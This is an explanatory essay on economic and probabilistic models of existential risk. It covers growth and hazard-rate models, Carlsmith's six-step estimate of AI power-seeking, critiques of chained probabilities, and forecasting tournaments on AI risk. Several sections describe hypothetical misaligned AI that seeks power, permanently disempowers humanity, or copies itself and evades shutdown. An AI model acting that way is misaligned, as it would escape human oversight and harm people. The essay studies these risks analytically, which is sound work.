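In the paper's example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume all the extra output, the hazard rate doubles. If they keep consumption where it was, *x* halves and so does the hazard rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner need β to be greater than α, because otherwise people could contain the risk only by becoming ever poorer.

At first the best choice is to give up nothing, and the hazard rate rises with technology. Once sacrifices become worthwhile, people make them up to the point where the last bit of consumption is worth exactly as much as the danger it adds. If δ is the hazard rate and *v* is the value of civilisation's future, that point is where

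C^(1−γ) = β × δ × v

When γ is above 1, the left side shrinks towards zero as consumption grows, while *v* approaches a ceiling, so δ must fall towards zero. With γ at 1.5 and technology growing by 2% a year, the hazard rate eventually falls by 0.4% a year, and consumption still grows by 0.8%. When γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls only in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is elapsed time. Each doubling of *t* then adds the same amount to the accumulated hazard, which grows without limit, so catastrophe is certain. When γ is below 1, the hazard rate settles at a constant level. Growth can then shorten civilisation's expected life, because a primitive society that stagnates at a very low risk might last much longer.

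Where survival is possible, speeding up technology lowers the risk in two ways. People pass through each level of technology sooner, as in the example above. They also expect a richer future, which makes protecting it worth a larger sacrifice now. Growth that goes on forever can still be too slow for anyone to survive in the long run. With the example's numbers, the hazard rate falls too slowly if technology grows in proportion to the fifth power of time or more slowly.

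Like the old simulation, the new one has a hazard rate of 0.1% today, a γ of 1.5 and a discount rate of 2%, but its chance of survival is about 65% instead of 19%. The main difference is that the hazard rate rises for about 25 years in the new simulation and for centuries in the old one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the date of the peak partly to make the graph clear, so neither percentage is a forecast. Jumping ten years ahead adds 0.7 percentage points to the chance of survival, because it skips ten years that each carry a risk of a little over 0.1%.

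The 2024 paper also covers step risks, which the first model lacked. Without any safety policy, faster progress lowers total risk only if ζ is below 1, as in the table above. If people respond to danger as the model assumes, this threshold rises to 1 + β/(γ − 1), or 5 in the example. A brief doubling of speed would then reduce the accumulated hazard by about a third, even if the hazard rate rises with the square of speed (ζ = 2).

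Much of that improvement comes from assuming that one safety measure covers every experiment under way. This is true of testing sewage for new pathogens, which costs the same however many laboratories might leak, but not of protective equipment, which each laboratory has to buy for itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their equation overstates the effect and that other plausible models would probably not share it.

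By December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner had changed their main claim. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), they say that total risk is lowest at a growth rate that is "typically positive and may easily be high". That rate may also be finite, according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), because the risk of each step can rise faster than the speed of progress.

In a variation on the two-stage example, 0.20 of the 0.25 accumulated hazard comes from living at dangerous levels, and the other 0.05 comes from steps whose hazard rate rises with the square of speed. At *s* times today's pace, the accumulated hazard is 0.20/s + 0.05s. It falls to a minimum of 0.20 at twice today's pace, then rises to 0.25 at four times and 0.52 at ten times. The jump from 3% to 30% growth that Davidson considered would be a tenfold acceleration, so a result that favours somewhat faster growth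 may not hold for explosive growth.

### Readers who were persuaded already

Aschenbrenner posted a draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019) for comments on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name leopold. Most early replies praised the paper without naming a view it had changed, and some of them came from people who had helped to organise or supervise the work. A year later, a commenter called Buck complained that others were treating the paper as a "strong update", and thought that such a simple model shouldn't influence anyone's beliefs very much. In 2022, another reader recommended the post for a review of the decade's best, but was still unsure whether he wanted more economic growth.

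The later versions mostly reached people who agreed with them. Cowen, who had commented on the 2024 paper, posted the abstract of the next version in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) and called it "self-recommending". He had criticised the assumptions of Ely and Szentes, whose model points to danger, but he did not object to any in this one. James Pethokoukis, who writes in favour of faster growth, presented the paper in Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration* as a version of a point from his own 2023 book.

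It is harder to trace how Aschenbrenner's and Trammell's own views changed. Aschenbrenner called his result counterintuitive, which suggests that he had expected something else, but he gave no earlier estimate. A commenter, riceissa, had argued that if growth stopped, no new dangerous inventions would appear and the hazard rate should fall close to zero. In May 2020 Trammell publicly conceded that the real hazard rate also depends on "experiments that might go wrong", which the model left out. He still guessed that halting growth would lower today's risk only from about 1% a century to 0.8%, because he thought most of it comes from existing weapons and an unstable climate. The 2024 paper then included a section on step risks. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, part of a series written with Trammell's input, had also suggested making risk depend on the rate of technological change.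 Criticism therefore probably changed the argument, and the result became more qualified, but there is no record of anyone changing their overall view about growth.

### Objections from politics and from AI

Buck had quoted Carl Shulman's objection that the model assumes away nearly the whole problem. It treats safety as something humanity chooses collectively by weighing danger against consumption. A world that chose this way would have no nuclear weapons and would have prepared for COVID-19 after SARS. But even the largest country suffers only a small part of the harm from a global catastrophe, so it has too little reason to pay for preventing one. Countries and companies also take risks because they fear falling behind a rival, and getting richer doesn't remove that fear.

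Those two complaints affect the 2024 model differently. If governments count only a tenth of the value of humanity's future, then with the paper's example numbers the long-run hazard rate is about six times as high at every date, but it falls just as fast. Survival becomes much less likely, but faster growth still helps. Rivalry could do more damage, because countries that spend more on dangerous technology as they get richer might never reach the downward part of the curve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can overturn their result, but say that the failure would have to be severe and lasting, as arms races have sometimes been.

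According to the digest *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad thought the Kuznets curve was the best argument that today's danger is temporary, but he objected that the 2020 model ties risk to consumption, whereas the worst risks plausibly come from technology itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their 2024 model escapes this criticism because better technology raises the hazard rate directly. In that model, though, people can still cancel the increase by using less of the technology. A commenter on leopold's post doubted that using less would work for AI, because once someone knows how to build a dangerous system, it may not matter whether there is one copy or a hundred.

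In Aschenbrenner's simulation, faster growth raises risk at first and lowers it only centuries later. As riceissa pointed out, only the early increase matters to anyone who expects AI to settle humanity's fate within a hundred years. A defender of the model agreed that the long-term benefits would never arrive in that case. He added that under other parameters both effects could occur within decades, and that fast AI progress might well speed them up this much.

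Faster progress is still dangerous if safety work can't keep up. riceissa cited two arguments for this. Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI risk, thinks that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and gets less effort, so slower progress gives people time to correct the imbalance. Yudkowsky thinks that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people than work on safe AI, and gains more from extra computing power.

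The 2024 paper formalizes this problem by letting safety measures improve over time regardless of technology. In the two-stage example, if the second stage becomes safe only when countries sign a treaty in year 100, the accumulated hazard at today's pace is still 0.25. At twice the pace, people spend 25 years in the first stage and 75 in the second, so the hazard rises to 0.325 and the probability of survival falls from 78% to 72%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result covers only an acceleration that brings forward everything relevant to safety equally, so it doesn't apply when AI progress moves faster than the work of making AI safe.

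A reader of *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* thought the argument probably fails if the peak in risk is high enough, as it might be with AGI. In the model, a higher peak doesn't justify crossing it slowly, but it may justify delaying the crossing. If the accumulated hazard of the crossing is 3, the chance of survival is 5%, and doubling the speed raises it only to 22%. A society that can stay where it is at a hazard rate of 0.01% a year has an 82% chance of lasting another two thousand years. It would not survive if it stayed there forever, but two thousand years might be enough to find a safer way across. The reader also suggested spending more on safety without slowing growth, which the model also supports.

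### Ord on whether the end comes sooner

The pace of progress affects humanity's chance of survival, and people also live better when progress comes early. The philosopher Toby Ord weighs both. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, he represents the future as a curve of how well humanity is doing at each moment, with the area under the curve as its total value. In *On the value of advancing progress* (2024), he asks what happens if a burst of progress permanently moves every kind of advance forward by one year.

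The value of faster progress depends on whether it also brings humanity's end forward. Suppose that the quality of life is 1 a year today and rises evenly to 11 over a thousand years, and that an outside event such as an asteroid then wipes out humanity. If progress is moved a year ahead, people skip a year at level 1 and gain one at level 11, so the future is worth 10 more. But if the end comes when technology reaches some fatal level, it also arrives a year earlier, so people lose a year at level 1 and gain nothing. Step risks work this way, because going faster doesn't change the chance of surviving them but does shorten history if humanity fails to survive.

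Ord concludes that we know too little about the end of humanity to say whether advancing progress is good, and that it may be better to change which kinds of progress come first. The example doesn't quite support the first conclusion, because the possible gain is ten times the possible loss. Someone would have to be more than 90% sure that advancing progress also brings the end forward before it looked bad. The objection becomes much stronger if a year's advance brings the end forward by two years, because people then also lose a year at level 11, which brings the total loss to 12.

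Discounting the distant future would restore the case for progress, but Ord objects, in a passage quoted in *Responses to Toby Ord’s ‘critique’ of progress studies*, that this would be "robbing tomorrow to pay for today". The only reply in that discussion cited Aschenbrenner's model, in which advancing progress makes an early end less likely. This answers Ord only if one accepts the model's assumptions about safety policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord for the informal observation that getting through a dangerous period quickly can be safer.

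Ord comes closest of these writers to reporting that a model changed his mind. He describes himself as an optimist and an advocate of progress who didn't want to weaken the case for it, and says he found the gap when he tried to model the value of progress clearly. The result went against his sympathies, so he probably didn't build the model to get it. However, he revised only his opinion of an argument. He gives no earlier estimate of the value of progress, and he doesn't conclude that progress is bad.

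### Learning by waiting or by use

All of these models leave out what people might learn about a technology's dangers over time. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman made such learning central in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, companies in many sectors can switch to a new technology that raises productivity but may turn out to be harmful. If it is, the harm appears at an unknown date, and some companies that switched can't switch back. Each year without visible harm makes it more likely that the technology is safe.

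Their most surprising result is that society should adopt a technology more slowly at first if it improves faster, as long as the possible damage grows in proportion to its productivity. An invented example shows why. A company produces 1 unit a year with the old technology and 1.2 with the new one. There is a 20% chance that the new technology is harmful, and if it is, a 10% chance each year that the harm appears. If the company is using the new technology when that happens, it loses 30% of that technology's output every year from then on, compared with never having adopted it. The company discounts the future at 6% a year.

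| Growth of the new technology | Value of the permanent loss, in years of current output | Expected cost of using it this year | Gain from using it this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 0.3/(0.06 − 0.02) = 7.5 | 15% of output | 17% of output |
| 4% a year | 0.3/(0.06 − 0.04) = 15 | 30% of output | 17% of output |

The expected loss this year is the size of the loss multiplied by the 2% chance that the harm appears this year. Companies should adopt the slower-growing technology at once but wait to adopt the faster-growing one, because faster growth makes a permanent loss larger without adding to this year's gain. After about two and a half years without harm, the chance that the faster-growing technology is dangerous has fallen to 16% and its yearly gain has risen to 25% of output, so adopting it becomes worthwhile. If the damage had a fixed size, faster growth would favour earlier adoption.

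Acemoglu and Lensman also find that unregulated companies adopt the technology too fast when they don't bear all the damage it causes, and that applying the same rule to every sector generally doesn't fully correct this.

The economist Joshua Gans disputed the case for delay in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). In his model, people discover harms by using AI. If that is true in the invented case, nobody learns anything by waiting two and a half years, and the chance of harm stays at 20%. Companies would have to wait more than four years, until the gain alone outweighed the expected harm. But suppose a tenth of them start at once, and any harm would show up just as quickly among them. The rest can then follow after two and a half years, and if the harm appears, only a tenth are stuck with it. Gans concludes that learning by use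 generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it.

The two models differ on whether AI's harms become known as time passes or only through use. Someone who expects laboratory tests to find the dangers has more reason to favor Acemoglu and Lensman's model, while Gans's model better suits someone who expects them to emerge only in real offices and hospitals. Gans changed the argument by showing that the case for delay depends on an assumption about how people learn of the harms. Neither model is evidence that an economist or a regulator changed their mind about AI.

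Both also require that people survive the harm and can respond to it. If the first sign that a technology is dangerous is that it kills everyone, surviving for a few years gives some reassurance, but limiting a trial to a tenth of companies doesn't limit the damage. Early use helps with this kind of risk only if smaller accidents come first.

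## Multiplying conditional probabilities to estimate the risk of catastrophe

The economists' models take the danger from AI as an input, and Jones made up his yearly risk of 1%. Because there are no past AI catastrophes to count, some researchers have estimated the danger by splitting a catastrophe into steps that must all happen. They give each step a conditional probability, which is its probability if all the earlier steps have happened, and multiply these probabilities together.

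If a river has a 10% chance of flooding this year and a flood has a 20% chance of breaking the levee, the chance of a flood that breaks the levee is 2%. The 20% has to be the chance that the levee breaks during a flood. Someone who estimated the chance that it breaks on an ordinary day would choose a much lower number, and the product would be too low.

When Cowen said that nobody had modelled existential risk from AI, a commenter pointed to an estimate by Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy that multiplied conditional probabilities. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) estimates how likely AI systems are to permanently take power from humanity by 2070.

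### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith was concerned with AI systems that he called APS, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion. They also make plans and carry them out, and they understand the world well enough to see what they could do with power over people. In his argument, misaligned systems are those that seek power in ways nobody intended because of problems with their objectives.

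| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far | Total if this step were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 12.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 7.9% |
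| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

The 65% for step 1 came from his own forecast, which drew on Open Philanthropy's research into AI progress. He had some doubt about step 2 because collections of specialised systems might do the same work without any of them planning like an agent.

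He found step 3 the hardest to judge. Developers train AI by selecting systems that behave well, without directly controlling their objectives, so he expected full alignment to be very difficult. But a system only needs to behave safely in the situations it meets. He also expected testing to expose many problems, and thought companies would have reasons not to release a system they distrusted. If step 3 were true, he expected less careful developers to deploy such systems anyway and push others to follow. Even then, $1 trillion of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and far less severe than humanity losing control of the world.

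The model multiplies the steps together, so raising any step by a tenth of its value raises the total by a tenth. But the steps differ in how far they can rise (see the last column), and only steps 3 and 5 could bring the total above 10% on their own. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the steps, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he wrote that his best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

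### From 5% to more than 10%

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. In an essay a year later, he explained that he had realised soon after releasing the report that 5% was too low. Together with the 65% for step 1, the 5% estimate implied that if APS systems existed, he would be about 92% confident that humanity would avoid this catastrophe. He didn't expect to feel that calm about machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion.

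Expecting AI sooner can't explain the whole change. With step 1 at 100% and the other steps unchanged, the total is only 7.9%, so he must also have come to think such systems more dangerous. He gave no new numbers for the steps, but small changes would have been enough. Raising only steps 2 to 5, to about 94%, 47%, 77% and 47%, brings the total to 10%, and few people could confidently choose between 40% and 47% for step 3.

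The model contributed to the revision by giving Carlsmith the 92% to compare with his expectations, but his reason for rejecting that figure came from outside the model. He was predicting how he would feel, which may be a poor guide to the real danger. His own example is someone with a fear of flying who knows that a crash will seem more likely once they are on the plane, but who shouldn't raise their estimate in advance. He thought AI was different because his future self would have more evidence, but said this was a judgement call.

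The essay also discusses how much a consistent forecaster can expect to change her mind. Her current estimate should equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold later. If she is at 5% now, she can't think it more than 50% likely that she will ever reach 10%, because a 50% chance of being at 10% already accounts for the whole 5%. Some increases are predictable and don't imply an earlier mistake. Someone who kept Carlsmith's other numbers, for example, would move from 5.1% to 7.9% as it became clear that APS systems were coming. Carlsmith himself had more than doubled his estimate, and he wasn't sure that he had seen enough new evidence to justify the increase. He concluded that he had probably "just" been wrong in 2021.

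This is one of the better-documented revisions, because both estimates are dated and refer to the same event, and Carlsmith explained the change himself. We learn less from it about the six steps than about the total, since we don't know which steps he would now change.

### What the reviewers thought

*Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* collects the comments that Open Philanthropy invited on the draft. The reviewers included Aschenbrenner, Garfinkel, Kokotajlo and Lifland. David Thorstad, who had also criticised Aschenbrenner's model of growth, put the risk at 0.00002%, about 250,000 times lower than Carlsmith's 5%. According to Carlsmith, Thorstad later thought even this number was too high, and doubted that estimating AI risk made good methodological sense.

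Giving each of the six steps a probability of a little under 8% would produce Thorstad's estimate of one in five million. Moderate scepticism about every step therefore multiplies into near-certainty that humanity is safe. To be consistent, someone with that estimate must also think there is at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that they will ever raise it to 0.2%.

Other reviewers thought Carlsmith's method gave too low a number. Lifland objected that the way the report splits up the risk may bias Carlsmith, his reviewers and his readers towards low estimates, and Nate Soares of MIRI had a similar concern.

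### "Dissolving AI Risk"

Bates argued in a 2022 contest essay, *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, and that people miss this because they use a single number for each step. The essay borrowed its method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens when reasonable guesses imply that there should be many civilisations. The paper argued that the average number of civilisations can be high even if there is a good chance that we are alone.

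Bates asked 42 readers of Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum to estimate the probability of each step in a series based on Carlsmith's. The survey set no deadline and assumed that someone invents AGI. A simulation then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times.

Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%. In the simulation, about half the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Their ordinary mean was 9.65%. Bates's headline figure was the geometric mean of the odds, 1.6%. Results very close to 0% or 100% count heavily in this kind of average.

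A hypothetical example shows why these numbers differ so much. Suppose a catastrophe requires four independent steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 90% or 10%.

| Steps at 90% | Chance of this combination | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 65.6% |
| 3 | 4 in 16 | 7.3% |
| 2 | 6 in 16 | 0.81% |
| 1 | 4 in 16 | 0.09% |
| 0 | 1 in 16 | 0.01% |

The median risk is 0.81%, and 11 of the 16 equally likely combinations carry a risk below 1%. But the mean is 6.25%, nearly eight times the median, and about two thirds of it comes from the one combination with every step at 90%. A high probability at one step can't offset a low probability at another, because multiplying by even 100% leaves the product unchanged. Bates was right that most combinations of uncertain steps can carry a low risk even when the average risk is substantial.

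### Why critics preferred the mean

Someone who doesn't know which combination is the real one should put the chance of catastrophe at 6.25%. In 1,600 such worlds, about 100 would suffer a catastrophe, compared with about 13 if the risk were 0.81% in every world.

A commenter on the essay illustrated this with two coins. One is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability. The chance that both land heads is therefore either 1% or 49%, with a mean of 25%. A bet that pays $80 if both land heads and loses $20 otherwise is worth taking, because it gains $5 on average. But the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of only 9%, so someone who relied on it would turn the bet down.

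Bates replied that the geometric mean was probably the better summary here, but that the choice wasn't worth arguing about at length, because any single average hides the distribution. Bates gave the example of someone who buys a house in an area where 10% of houses catch fire each year. A builder tells the owner that houses wired by one bad electrician have a 50% chance of fire each year and all the others have a 1% chance. The owner might pay for expensive insurance knowing only the 10% figure, but after finding out who did the wiring, should either sell at once or stop worrying. Bates likewise wanted funders to spend more on finding out whether the risk from AI is high or low.

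That is a good reason to investigate the risk, but it doesn't make the probability 1.6%. Until the owner finds out who did the wiring, the chance of fire is still 10%. The survey is also a weaker guide than knowing who did the wiring, because it measures disagreement between people. If three quarters of experts say a step is nearly certain and the rest say it is nearly impossible, they might all be responding to the same evidence, and it may not become clear soon who is right.

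Other commenters objected to mixing different people's answers. In one example, an optimist gives each of the six steps a 10% probability, which multiplies to one in a million, and a pessimist gives each 99%, which multiplies to 94%. The mean of the two results is 47%. If a computer instead picks each step's answer at random from the two people, the mean falls to 2.6%, because nearly every combination includes some of the optimist's answers. People who are optimistic about one step tend to be optimistic about others, and mixing their answers removes that correlation.

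Bates tested the effect of mixing different respondents' answers by multiplying each respondent's own answers together. The mean rose from about 9.6% to 17.3%, and the geometric mean from 1.6% to 2.3%. Bates accepted that mixing might have roughly halved the result, but thought an error of that size acceptable when the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude. Another commenter asked what would happen without the most extreme answers. Dropping the highest and lowest tenth of answers for each step raised the geometric mean to about 7%, and Bates acknowledged having overlooked an important limitation.

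The 1.6% was also lower than almost every respondent's own estimate. Bates thought the respondents had made the same mistake as earlier writers on the Fermi paradox. But a respondent who gives a single probability may already have averaged over high-risk and low-risk worlds, in which case there is no mistake to correct. The objections don't refute Bates's point about the shape of the distribution, but if the mean is the right measure, the survey supports a risk of about 17%.

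### A forecast of 0.4% for transformative AGI

Multiplying conditional probabilities can also give a forecast of when AI will arrive. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, set a high bar for transformative AGI: it must do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They listed steps in software, hardware, and society and politics, and gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones had succeeded. Their estimates ranged from 16% to 95%, and the product was 0.4%.

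Developments up to 2026 support the software steps more clearly than the others. AI systems' time horizons have kept growing, and AI does a rising share of Anthropic's research. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI were both well before 2043, though their definition does not require AGI to cost no more than human labour. But GPT-6 fails at some debugging tasks, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said such uneven ability would not be enough.

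The evidence on hardware is mixed. AI companies now invest so much that a lack of money looks like less of an obstacle than it might have in 2023. But the definition includes price, and heavy spending does not show that AI will do most jobs more cheaply than people.

The social and political steps are the hardest to check, because they require society to avoid a serious disruption for the whole period. For example, if there was a 70% chance in 2023 of avoiding some disruption for 20 years, with the same risk each year, then after three years without it, the chance of avoiding it for the remaining 17 would have risen only to 74%.

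If the least likely step, at 16%, were certain to happen, the total would rise only from 0.4% to 2.5%, and making any other single step certain would raise it less. Anyone who thinks transformative AGI by 2043 is likely must therefore disagree with the estimates for several steps, or think that multiplying them in this way gives too low a number.

### Do long chains push estimates down?

Yudkowsky calls this problem the multiple stage fallacy. Part of the problem is that people are reluctant to give very high probabilities. Someone who never gives any step more than 90% can't get a final estimate above about 53% with six steps, 35% with ten or 12% with twenty, whatever the evidence. Adding steps then lowers the estimate even if the new steps are almost certain.

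People also struggle to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened. This matters most when the steps share a cause. In the four-step example, suppose that a single fact, such as how fast AI improves, is equally likely to put all four steps at 90% or all four at 10%. Each step considered alone still has a 50% chance, and multiplying those chances gives 6.25%. But the true risk is the average of 65.6% and 0.01%, or about 33%.

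The multiplication rule still works if the forecaster uses the right conditional probabilities. Once the first step has happened, she is probably in a world where every step is likely, so she should give the second step 82%, the third 89% and the fourth 90%. Multiplying these by the first step's 50% gives 33%. A forecaster who gives all four steps 50% has estimated each one without taking into account that the earlier ones happened.

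A chain of conditional probabilities can also leave out other routes to the same result. Carlsmith called his estimate a lower bound for this reason. Someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity even without strong incentives, or deploy a misaligned system by accident, and less capable systems might seek power. He guessed that such cases added one or two percentage points.

But a model can also leave out routes to safety. A later essay on the Effective Altruism Forum included the possibility that researchers would solve alignment either before or after the point when AI would otherwise cause a catastrophe, which lowered the estimated risk by about a third.

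Lifland objected that Carlsmith asks how a catastrophe could happen rather than how humanity might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. This choice can determine whether a forecaster's reluctance to give high probabilities makes the future look safe or dangerous. If reaching safety also takes six steps and a cautious forecaster gives each 80%, the estimated chance of reaching it by 2070 is only 26%. The other 74% isn't all catastrophe, since humanity might still be on its way to safety then.

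Carlsmith knew about these biases and tried rewording his argument. A three-step version used probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to just under 5%. This is only weakly reassuring, because he deliberately kept his probabilities consistent between versions and admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of the original six steps.

His main defence was that using fewer steps can introduce the opposite error. Some events do require many conditions to hold, and a forecaster who estimates the overall probability directly may forget some of them. Bias in one method also doesn't show that another method is better.

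The steps also help people find where they disagree. One critic mocked Carlsmith online for giving only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build AI that acts as an agent. Step 2 is about whether there will be strong incentives to build systems with all three properties, so readers can see that the critic misunderstood it. They could not have checked this if Carlsmith had published only the 5%.

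In Bates's survey, the 14 people who considered themselves at least marginally expert were more worried than the rest. Nearly all of the difference came from one step, whether misaligned AI would take power from all of humanity. The experts thought there was a three in four chance that people could not stop it, while the non-experts put that chance at roughly one in two. The two groups largely agreed about how hard alignment would be, so debating that would have done little to bring their estimates closer.

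## Studies of whether quantitative argument moves groups of forecasters

Most of the changes of mind described so far come from people who chose to write about them. Three projects in 2022 and 2023 are less prone to this selection bias, because the organisers picked the participants or judges before anyone knew whom the arguments would persuade.

### A tournament that rewarded persuasion

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast the risks from threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Anyone with a persuasive argument about AI risk therefore had a reason to share it.

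*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) reports only "minimal convergence of beliefs" among participants. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Experts were more worried than superforecasters about every threat, but the gap was much wider for AI. Participants read numerical arguments in one another's written reasons, but there was no explicit model that everyone had to work through.

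Some readers blamed the tournament's format. Scott Alexander thought that many participants had barely encountered arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant recalled that his team wrote fewer comments as the tournament went on.

### Eight weeks of argument between two groups

The Institute tested these explanations in April and May 2023 by holding a structured debate between 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of AI-caused extinction below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, some recommended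 by Open Philanthropy's staff.

Before the debate, the organisers asked the sceptics to read Holden Karnofsky's "most important century" essays and other material suggested by Open Philanthropy's staff. Karnofsky's essays cite Roodman's projection. Most of the sceptics also attended three question sessions with AI risk specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

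The sceptics therefore saw the output of at least one explicit model, but only in an essay. Rosenberg and colleagues don't describe any exercise in which participants ran a model or changed its parameters. The two groups mostly exchanged verbal arguments with probabilities attached.

| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
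| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |

An existential catastrophe here means extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below 1 million or world GDP below $1 trillion for a million years. Carlsmith estimated the probability of a broader outcome, the permanent loss of power.

The sceptics' arguments explain little of the fall in the concerned group's forecasts. Six of the 11 lowered their forecasts, and three of those six cited the political response, as regulators and the public were starting to react just after GPT-4 came out. Those three moved from 60% to 30%, from 25% to 20% and from 21% to 18%, accounting for about three quarters of the fall in the group's mean. A fourth cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arose, the only stated reason that looks like a quantitative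 argument. The fifth now thought it more likely that AI would take over without causing an existential catastrophe, and the sixth gave no reason.

Five of the sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them. Another sceptic's forecast rose only because the original contained a typing error.

The sceptic group excluded anyone whom the tournament had persuaded to raise their forecast above 1%, so its members had already resisted months of argument. This selection bias runs in the opposite direction from the usual one, and a fresh group might have moved more.

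### What would change their minds

Participants suggested questions that events would settle by 2030, and the Institute measured how much they would learn from each answer. Suppose a participant puts the risk at 20% and thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show some dangerous ability by 2030. She would raise her estimate to 28% if it does, so to be consistent she must lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't. A question like this would be about as informative as the best ones the concerned group found.

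The table gives each group's median answers to some of the questions. The current medians were 25% for the concerned group and 0.1% for the sceptics.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
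| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The tournament's median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |

Among the questions due to resolve by 2030, each group would learn most from news that people like themselves had changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would take such a change as a sign of new evidence, rather than copy their peers. But the sceptics wouldn't change their estimates at all if alignment researchers became less worried, so they evidently didn't expect whatever convinced those researchers to convince them.

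Answering the question about METR would narrow the gap between the groups the most, but only by about 5%, or about one percentage point. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, but the sceptics thought such a finding very unlikely. Most of the expected narrowing comes from the case in which METR finds nothing by the end of 2030 and the concerned group lowers its estimate slightly.

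These answers are an imperfect guide to what would change people's forecasts. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the project, partly because governments and the public were paying more attention.

### The AI Worldviews Contest

While the two groups were arguing, Open Philanthropy was running a contest to invite challenges to its own views. In March 2023 it announced $225,000 in prizes for six essays on when transformative AI would arrive or how much risk it posed. Schukraft reports in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the contest received 135 essays. According to *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, the judges looked for considerations that changed their beliefs or made an issue clearer. They also rewarded clear statements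 of views they didn't share, so a prize isn't evidence that a judge changed her mind.

At least three of the winning entries were quantitative. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow used economists' standard theory of interest rates to argue that markets don't expect transformative AI soon. Zach Freitas-Groff estimated the risk from the record of comparable events, and Alex Bates won with the survey and simulation that put the risk at 1.6%. Unlike the participants in the Institute's two projects, these judges certainly read explicit models.

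The contest judges' views changed little. Jason Schukraft of Open Philanthropy, replying to a reader under the forum version of *Announcing the Winners*, wrote that he wouldn't interpret the entries as "collectively moving our views a ton". He added that the winners were naturally more sceptical of AI risk than the judges, because the contest was looking for the best challenges to the judges' views. His reply is useful because it comes from the people who had asked to be persuaded, but he gave no probabilities from before or after the contest, and one judge's views might have changed a lot while the others' did not. Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute a separate $75,000 prize for its work on the tournament, in which few people had been persuaded.

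No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have recorded people's beliefs before and after they used or read a quantitative model of AI. Such a study would directly test whether these models change people's beliefs.

### Why a small average change is hard to interpret

A group of 11 is too small to show that an argument persuades nobody. Even if the argument would greatly change the mind of one person in ten, a random group of 11 would include no such person 31% of the time.

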